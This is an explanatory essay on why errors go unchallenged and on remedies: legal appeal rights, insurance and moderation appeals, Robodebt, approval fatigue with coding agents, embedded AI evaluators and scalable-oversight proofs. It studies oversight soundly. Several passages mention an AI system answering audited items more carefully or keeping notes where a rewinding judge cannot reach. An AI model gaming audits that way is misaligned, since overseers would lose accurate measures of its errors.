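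A safety lead differs from an ordinary objector because the lead has to examine the finished product and can correct it without persuading a judge. The results come only from Claude models, on jobs designed so that safety and business goals conflicted. In a further test with ten consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent. For some other models, the team and single-agent scores differed little to begin with.

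### Not looking, not finding and not being heard

A false claim can survive because the critic doesn't look, because it looks and doesn't find the fault, or because it objects and the judge does nothing. Suppose that 100 claims are false. The critic examines 80, finds the fault in 60 of those and objects, and the judge upholds 45 of the 60 objections. Then 55 false claims stand:

| What happened | False claims that stand |
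|---|---|
| The critic did not look | 20 |
| The critic looked but did not find the fault | 20 |
| The critic objected but the judge did not act | 15 |

Critics objected to 60 per cent of false claims, but that figure doesn't show why they didn't object to the other 40 per cent. To find out, researchers need a record of what the critic did. Srinivasan and colleagues could see from the transcripts whether anyone had run the complete program. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, every critic had to assess the solution, so when critics didn't object, it was mostly because they had looked and not found the error.

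Counting the objections that had no effect requires comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic accepted a wrong solution in 13.0 per cent of 988 tasks, and the judge in 14.9 per cent. In at least 1.9 per cent of tasks, or about 19, the judge must therefore have accepted a wrong solution that the critic had opposed. The number may be much higher, because the judge may also have rejected some wrong solutions that the critic had accepted.

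Fixing one of these failures leaves the others in place. If the critic in the example found every fault in the 80 claims it examined, but the judge still upheld only three-quarters of its objections, 40 false claims would stand. The same number would stand if the judge upheld every sound objection but the critic got no better. If the critic examined all 100 claims but neither became more accurate, about 44 would stand.

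## How often people object to AI systems and their makers

AI systems acting as critics stay silent mostly because they miss the fault. People often suspect a mistake at once, as when an insurer refuses a patient a scan or a benefit claimant is billed for money they never owed. Whether they object depends on whether they know they can, how much trouble it is and what they stand to gain. For a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions, objecting is less trouble, but the decision comes up many times a day. A safety researcher inside an AI company may have a great deal to lose by objecting.

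### What European law grants

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical case. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

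Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer really considers each application and uses the software's output as one factor. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

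Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. People can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026.

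Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. Suppose a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of job applicants, thinks it over and rejects someone near the bottom. That applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but can't contest the decision under Article 22, because a person made it. To challenge the rejection, the applicant would need another law, such as one against discrimination.

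Both rights also require the person affected to start the process. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues that people accept authority more readily when they can get "a credible second look". Abiri means an impartial review with a published timetable, an explanation, and remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcome.

### Appeals against health insurers

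American health insurance has some of the best figures on how often people use a right to object. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published figures cover all refusals and don't separate those cases from the rest.

Many insurers require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans, insurers ruled on nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

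Appeals are much rarer among people who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims for treatment within the insurers' networks and at least 262,982 appeals, or roughly one appeal for every 320 refusals. Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered. Some people can then take the case to an independent reviewer, but only about 4 per cent of those whose appeals failed did so.

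The latest figures, for 2025, come from reports that large insurers had to post on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed 67 per cent of the prior authorisation refusals that people appealed. The figure was 47 per cent in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the marketplace. The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage may not be a real change, because the 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers also didn't have to say how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

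Some people probably fail to object because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, only 40 per cent of insured people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent weren't sure. Among marketplace customers, 34 per cent knew of the right. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

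Effort matters too, since KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors. But with an 80 per cent chance of success, an appeal over a $1,000 scan is worth about $800 on average, which would justify a lot of paperwork. Many of those who gave up must have had weaker cases or not known how good their chances were.

People also have little reason to appeal some refusals. A quarter of the reasons marketplace insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent concerned medical necessity. A clinic that misspelt a name on a claim can send a corrected one without appealing. KFF points out that if the clinic files the correction as a new claim, the old one stays in the data as a refusal even after the insurer pays. So an appeal rate of 0.3 per cent doesn't mean that 99.7 per cent of these people went without coverage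 for their care.

### What a low appeal rate and a high success rate show

The Medicare Advantage figures don't prove that four in five refusals are wrong, since people choose which ones to appeal.

If every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, insurers corrected about 9 per cent of all refusals and confirmed about 2 per cent. Nobody re-examined the other 88.5 per cent, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the uncontested ones were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

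That range is too wide to be very useful, but even a cautious guess within it is worrying. If uncontested refusals were only a quarter as likely to be wrong as contested ones, about 730,000 of them would have been mistakes, compared with the about 380,000 mistakes that appeals corrected.

However, a reversed refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, because the doctor left out a document and supplied it only with the appeal. Even then, the patient needed the treatment and had to wait for it. A high success rate is good evidence that the first decision is unreliable in the kind of case people contest, whether the insurer or the paperwork is at fault. It is also a good reason to tell more people that they can appeal.

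The success rate of appeals also depends on what happens after an insurer rejects one. A refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer in Medicare Advantage, but not in Medicaid or the marketplace. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. Centene's results fit that explanation. It reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but 54 per cent in the marketplace. The patients and treatments differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it seems unlikely that Centene's first decisions were so much worse in Medicare Advantage.

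### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act makes objecting easier. When a large online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons, and the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't decide complaints using software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, free or for a small fee, though its ruling doesn't bind the platform.

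People have used the first of these rights on a large scale. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or 30 per cent. Far fewer users took their cases to the dispute bodies, which reviewed a little over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 52 per cent of those they closed.

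Platforms log billions of moderation decisions a year in a public EU database, so 165 million complaints cover only a small share. Many of the unchallenged decisions concern spam or fake accounts, whose owners have little to gain from a human review. The dispute bodies' higher success rate covers only people who had already lost once and still thought they were right. Still, complaints led to 50 million reversals, most of which probably would not have happened if complaining had been as slow as an insurance appeal.

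### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a successful objection may do little for anyone else. Its software, which was not AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half, earning nothing. The software spread that income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights without work, and so calculated that the government had overpaid them. To disprove the debt, the person had to produce payslips or bank records that might be several years old.

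Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove that a debt existed. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using averages. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this first level, and those decisions didn't bind the government in other cases. An appeal would have gone to a higher level, where decisions were usually public. By not appealing, the government gave up one debt and could keep billing other people on the same basis.

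The government tried something similar in court. When Madeleine Masterton sued over a Robodebt in early 2019, the government recalculated the debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Prosecutors have the same effect when they withdraw forensic software that a defence lawyer is close to examining. But in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) criticised the failure to act on the tribunal's rulings.

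The people who appealed were right, and the tribunal often ruled in their favor. In Abiri's terms, it corrected outcomes but not the rule. One published ruling in 2017 that applied to every similar debt could have spared most of the people who never objected.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

AI coding agents usually ask before they run a command or change a file, so the user can object first. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests.

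We can't tell from that figure alone whether users are paying attention. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse 700. If ten of the requests were harmful, the 700 might include all ten or none. Most requests are for ordinary things like running a test, and even a careful user would approve nearly all of those.

But there are good reasons to expect users to check requests carelessly. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and it takes 20 seconds to read each one properly, a user spends about five and a half hours reading for every harmful request they find. Few people will keep that up. Anthropic had already warned of "approval fatigue" in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), since people who constantly click "approve" may stop looking at what they are approving. Users aren't punished for refusing, and each check takes little effort, but the effort adds up over many requests.

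Experienced users ask for fewer of these decisions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often while the agent was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after each message from the user.)

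Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it may be a better use of their attention. But the figures don't measure safety. People interrupt an agent to stop a mistake, but also to add a detail or because they've changed their minds. Experienced users may also give it harder jobs, and those who disliked the tool will have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

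Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff had less to object to, but they also had less reason to keep watching, which is how people stop checking when errors become rare.

Watching an agent instead of approving each action works only if the user can undo what the agent has done. A user can easily reverse a bad edit to a file, but by the time they notice an email to a customer, it is too late to object. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

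### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Ordinary users see only what an AI company releases. Outside evaluators can examine models still in training, internal records and the company's own safety tests, but only on terms the company accepts.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore examine the material and publish conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs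 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers which of them depended on missing evidence.

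The right to disclose the redactions is valuable because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't let them check the conclusions. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have no way to choose between them. Another group couldn't easily repeat the work, either. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and involved about 15 interviews, and Anthropic didn't pay METR for it.

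On 27 November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

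Byrne has the better argument. Worry about competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to read it in private. Anthropic could reply that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Someone would then have to decide whose interest matters more, and at present Anthropic makes that decision.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

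OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the people overseeing them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot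 like contract work.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees, and says plainly that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The published terms differ in several ways:

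| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Over eleven weeks for the November report | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
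| Other limits on publication | None listed in the report's summary of redactions | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last limit on Transluce could matter a great deal, because its staff will have access to at least one internal model and can't tell the public if they find that it deceives people. They can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee can therefore judge Transluce's objections, though it sits within OpenAI's structure.

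Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, so it has no fee to lose, but it may have other things to lose. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on requests for more access, and the two organisations plan a deeper assessment in early 2027, with details still unsettled. An evaluator that wants to work with OpenAI again has some reason to avoid conflict. There is no sign that this has influenced anyone's findings, and OpenAI would look bad if it dropped a critic. Transluce has also promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant the requests.

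### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see more than any evaluator, but they risk their jobs if they object. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before the pilot, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

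The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from the investigation. A company has to be able to enforce rules on confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them like anyone else. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, another employee who works with an outside evaluator and isn't sure what the three did wrong may decide to say less.

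Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that a monitoring system often fails. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee who speaks up takes a personal risk without knowing whether the public will ever hear what they said.

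## Ways to lower the cost of objecting or do without objections

A remedy has to fit the reason people don't object. An employee who is afraid to speak up needs protection, a defendant who hasn't seen the evidence needs to see it, and a bored checker needs a reason to look. Where no remedy fits, the alternative is to check claims whether or not anyone objects.

### Smaller penalties for objecting

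The Plea Bargaining Blog's *ABA CJS Plea Bargaining Task Force Releases Report* (2023) lists the 14 principles that the American Bar Association's task force proposed. Several would make it easier to contest a charge. The task force wants to eliminate the trial penalty and stop the use of bail or detention to induce guilty pleas. It also wants defence lawyers to have a real chance to investigate without risking a penalty for their clients.

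Suppose a prosecutor offers a year in prison, and fighting the charge costs the equivalent of 30 days. By the earlier formula, the sentence after trial then decides who gains by contesting the charge:

| Sentence after trial | Contesting pays if the chance of conviction is below |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 23% |
| 18 months | 61% |
| 1 year | 92% |

Without a trial penalty, even most defendants facing strong evidence would do better at trial. The prosecutors' association, NDAA (2023), objects that the reforms would require spending "never seen in the history of the nation". This is a good argument against abolishing the penalty, but a weaker one against limiting it. If the sentence after trial were capped at one and a half times the offer, a defendant with an even chance of acquittal would contest the charge, and one almost certain to lose would still plead guilty.

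Prosecutors could avoid such a limit by making harsher offers. Courts would also need a record of each offer to enforce the limit, and they seldom have one. The task force recommends collecting the history of offers for every plea.

The bail studies are the best evidence that defendants behave differently when fighting charges is less of a burden, since release before trial made guilty pleas less common. Developers can reduce the burden of objecting for AI critics by changing how they score them, but the critics may then raise more hopeless objections.

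### Rewards for finding errors

An overseer can also pay for successful objections. The reward has to be larger when errors are rarer. If a check costs $1 and one answer in 200 is wrong, a checker with nothing else at stake needs at least $200 per error. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the checker needs at least $10,000. The overseer pays about $1 per answer checked in both cases, so rewards don't make checking cheaper, but they do avoid paying checkers who only pretend to check.

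Software projects use such rewards, known as bug bounties, to find security flaws. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. Its developers said that the incentives had led to abuse and that invalid reports were overwhelming a small team, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He had also tried banning people, who could open a new account the next day, and public shaming, which helped but not enough.

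Google ran into the same problem despite having far more staff. In early October 2026 it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its open-source reward programme. Invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist, writes Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

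When AI makes reports of software flaws cheap to write, developers will almost inevitably receive many invalid ones. Suppose AI can write a report for $1 and a valid one earns $500. Sending reports is then profitable as long as more than one in 500 is valid. If a developer needs half an hour to reject each invalid report, finding one real flaw could take 250 hours. A $20 deposit, which reporters lose if they are wrong, raises the break-even rate to about one in 25 and cuts the work to around 12 hours. But the deposit is also a penalty for failed objections, so it will deter some people who have valid reports but can't spare $20 or doubt that the developers will believe them.

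AI-generated reports can still be useful. Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes a batch of 45 findings from 2026, of which 41 pointed to something wrong with the code. The developers confirmed five of these as security flaws and judged the other 36 to be ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four findings, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

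The harm from weak objections depends largely on how quickly a judge can dismiss them. In cross-examination, the critic has to name one faulty step, which the judge can check almost at once. A bounty could similarly require each report to include a short program that triggers the flaw, so that a computer can reject any report whose program fails to do so. However, some real flaws are hard to demonstrate this way.

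### Information before the decision

The task force also wants defendants to receive all available evidence, including any that points to innocence, early enough to review it before they plead guilty. This would help defendants who would object if they saw the evidence, but it would do less for those who face a large trial penalty.

Colorado has adopted a narrower rule for field drug tests. If police used such a test, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020* (2026) requires the judge to warn the defendant before accepting a plea to drug possession. The judge must explain that field tests can give false positives and are inadmissible in court, and that the defendant can plead not guilty and request a laboratory test. If police used a field test and the only suspected offence is a level 1 drug misdemeanour or a municipal possession charge, they must issue a summons instead of making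 an arrest. This removes the pressure to plead guilty to get out of jail, which the Colorado General Assembly (2025) had recognised.

The law took effect on 26 March 2026. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1020 Fiscal Note* (2026) predicts minimal extra work for the courts and no need for new funding, which suggests that the state's analysts expect few defendants to ask for a test. Someone who has unknowingly bought fake drugs can hear the warning and still see nothing to contest. The law doesn't require officials to track which test police used. Tracking this would cost $8,800, the Department of Public Safety estimated. Without such records, it will be hard to tell whether the warning works.

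Later defendants also need to know about challenges to forensic software that ended in a withdrawal or a plea deal instead of a ruling. Court clerks could cheaply keep a register of challenges, listing the software, the alleged fault, the access the defence obtained and how the challenge ended. In the earlier example of the DNA program, a judge would then find ten abandoned challenges instead of an apparently clean record. That wouldn't prove the program faulty, but it would be a good reason to ask for tests. Prosecutors might respond by settling before the defence files anything, so the register would work better alongside the task force's proposed record of plea offers.

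### Testing whether checkers are paying attention

Blockchain checkers may have all the information they need and still not check the results, because fraud is so rare. Lee proposed the Randomized Attention Test in 2025 to give them a reason to work even when every result is honest. The test uses the short code that a submitter posts with each result. That code combines two others, which anyone who has processed the transactions already has.

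1. The submitter posts a result and its code.
2. A program on the blockchain occasionally orders a test and picks one checker at random.
3. The checker has to send the two underlying codes before a deadline.
4. The program combines them and compares the outcome with the posted code.

A checker who sends the right codes passes, and one who doesn't reply loses money. If the codes don't match, the submitter or the checker must have made a mistake, and a full dispute begins.

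Suppose that doing the work costs a checker *c* per result, the program tests a share *t* of results, there are *N* checkers, and failing to reply costs *F*. Working pays if

*c* ≤ *tF*/*N*

Lee assumes running costs of $600 a month and a new result every ten minutes, which makes *c* about 14 cents. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, testing about 0.28 per cent of results is enough. Each checker would then face a test about once every 75 days. Doubling the number of checkers would require doubling either the number of tests or the penalty.

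This condition doesn't depend on the fraud rate. In the ordinary checking game, honest submitters give checkers a reason to stop checking, but here a checker who stops still risks the penalty. Lee shows that if the condition holds, there is an equilibrium in which all the checkers work and the submitter is honest. This remains true even if a cheating submitter can prevent tests on false results, because the tests on honest results are enough to keep the checkers working.

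The analysis assumes that a working checker always notices fraud and wins the dispute. Lee acknowledges that passing the test doesn't prove a checker can file a successful challenge, and cites a 2024 configuration fault at a rollup called Kroma. The two codes are also the same for everyone, so a lazy checker could copy them from a diligent one.

An overseer can plant answers with known errors among the AI answers that people review and count how many of the errors the reviewers catch. This gives reviewers a reason to pay attention and measures their skill. If they catch 20 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss about half of similar errors that occur naturally. That estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the ones the AI system makes.

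### Confirmation that nobody has to request

In February 2015, Harris County prosecutors began requiring a laboratory to confirm the drug before they would accept a guilty plea to drug possession, Inger Chandler told Medill on the Hill. The ABA Journal describes the policy as covering felony cases. Unlike Colorado's warning, the rule protects defendants who believe they had drugs and those whose lawyers never think to ask for a test. Portland adopted a similar rule. In 2016, a panel created by Texas lawmakers called on laboratories to confirm drug evidence in every prosecution, according to ProPublica's *Houston police end drug tests that helped produce wrongful convictions*.

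Most of these laboratory tests will confirm what the police said. The Quattrone Center estimates that field tests falsely implicate about 30,000 people a year, according to *Report finds 'false positive' field drug tests lead to wrongful convictions*, the University of Pennsylvania's summary of its study. If each of the 773,000 arrests led to a laboratory test, there would be about 26 tests for every person cleared. The center says that the true error rate is unknown, so that ratio could be much higher or lower.

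Waiting for laboratory results can be a greater burden than the testing itself, because results may take weeks or months, as Criminal Legal News points out. If a laboratory must confirm the drug before a plea, a guilty defendant can no longer plead guilty at once and go home on probation, and so may be worse off unless the court grants release. Chandler said that Harris County's courts had begun to release many more low-level drug defendants before trial. The Quattrone Center recommends that police release people with a citation while the laboratory runs its tests.

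The center also recommends letting people withdraw a guilty plea if the laboratory later finds no drug. A defendant could then go home immediately and still benefit from the test, if somebody acted on the result. In Harris County, Chandler's unit now handles all such results itself.

Laboratory tests can identify a powder but not whether a burn pattern proves arson. In 2001, after two juries had failed to agree, a third convicted Angela Garcia of murder over a house fire that killed her two young daughters. More than a decade later, two fire scientists were ready to testify that she hadn't set the fire. Prosecutors offered to replace her life sentence with one that would free her within six years. She accepted, so the hearing where the scientists would have testified never took place.

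Ziegler, in *The Plea Colloquy as Scientific Inquiry* (2026), recounts this case and proposes that plea hearings examine scientific evidence. The proposal has two versions. In one, the prosecutor states the scientific basis for the evidence or supplies a supporting article. In the other, the judge asks whether the defence lawyer has explained any known challenges to this type of evidence, whether the expert is a scientist or a police officer with special training, and whether the defendant is relying on the evidence being sound. If the science later proves wrong, the defendant can use the answers to argue that the plea was uninformed. Ziegler says judges could introduce this themselves, at no expense.

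The proposal takes so little work because nobody has to test anything. Ziegler expects judges to trust what prosecutors tell them about forensic methods, so their statements may get little scrutiny. Another proposed question is whether the defendant understands that scientific evidence may become less reliable over time. A court could treat a "yes" as accepting that risk, which would make the plea harder to undo. Still, the questions would have helped Amy Albritton, because an honest answer would have revealed that no laboratory had tested the crumb.

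### Random audits

Confirming every claim takes too much work for most AI output. Checking a random sample takes far less and shows roughly how many errors there are, but it corrects only the errors in the sample.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate.

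Auditors also miss errors. If they spot only half, a set of claims with 2 per cent wrong will look to them like one with 1 per cent wrong. The same clean sample then shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 600 checks.

The calculation hardly depends on the total number of claims, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million answers as for 10,000. In Houston, testing 300 randomly chosen samples after the plea could have shown whether field tests were wrong in about 0.4 per cent of guilty pleas or about 10 per cent. It would have turned up about one error at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher. The Quattrone Center recommends regular blind audits to find out how often the tests are wrong.

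Audits are much less useful against rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 would cause serious harm, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. If an AI system has information about which answers people will check, it can also answer those more carefully, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the system has finished.

### Proofs without an opponent

A person can also check random parts of a single claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and compares them with the records. The organiser accepts the schedule after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure.

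This works poorly if only one of the schedule's 100 requirements has a conflict. The organiser would need 299 independent random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent, while reading the whole list would take only 100. If ten requirements had conflicts, 29 checks would be enough. More checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If the organiser misreads 1 per cent of sound entries, a correct schedule has a 75 per cent chance of passing 29 checks but only a 5 per cent chance of passing 299. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure, with mixed results, but they used only AI models and so did not measure how reliably people would do this.

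Chen and colleagues replace the opponent in a debate with random checks. They treat a task as a long calculation that relies on many answers from a person or a database. In the fastest version, the AI system first commits to all the answers by sending a short code that would expose any later change. It then provides a cryptographic proof that its conclusion follows from those answers, and the judge checks a few of them directly.

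For this to work, the task has to be robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers can't change the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. If it is false, 300 random checks would then catch at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the audit. A task isn't robust if its conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 answers, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for every task. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but people then have to answer more questions.

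They offer another method for answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple type of algebraic formula. Two different formulas of this type agree at very few points, so a single random check will almost certainly expose a false one. Databases can be converted to this form, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to follow such a formula.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have a judge save an AI system's state, ask a question, and restore the saved state before asking the next one, which a judge can't do with a human witness. The system can't tailor its answers to earlier questions because it has no memory of them. This removes the need for cryptography.

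They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether an image classifier would label most of a large set of partial views, each showing six pixels, as a particular digit. With about 67 million views, the judge needed a median of 80 answers from the classifier, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Proving the result took the other side about 60 times as long as calculating it.

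So few checks were enough because the task was unusually robust, typically tolerating errors in about 30 per cent of the answers. If it tolerated errors in only 1 per cent, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks. Guan and colleagues also selected images that met a minimum standard of robustness, and they acknowledge that for a simple majority vote the judge could sample the views without any proof. The method is meant for tasks where later questions depend on earlier answers, but they didn't test it on any. It also fails if the system can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't rewind, so an AI agent would have to be cut off from the internet and shared files during questioning.

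Digital signatures can remove the need for robustness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a scheme in which whoever supplies an answer signs it with a signature that nobody else can forge. The AI system then proves that its conclusion follows from genuine signed answers. This works even if a single wrong answer out of 1,000 would change the result. But the system has to obtain all 1,000 answers first, so the scheme saves no work for a person who supplies them. The judge also has to trust the signer, since a laboratory can sign a mistaken result.

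With all these methods, a claim fails unless the AI system proves it, so a lack of objections no longer counts in the claim's favour. But someone has to write the task as a precise calculation, which is easy for adding up eight weights and much harder for judging whether a research plan is sensible.

### A plan for 10,000 answers

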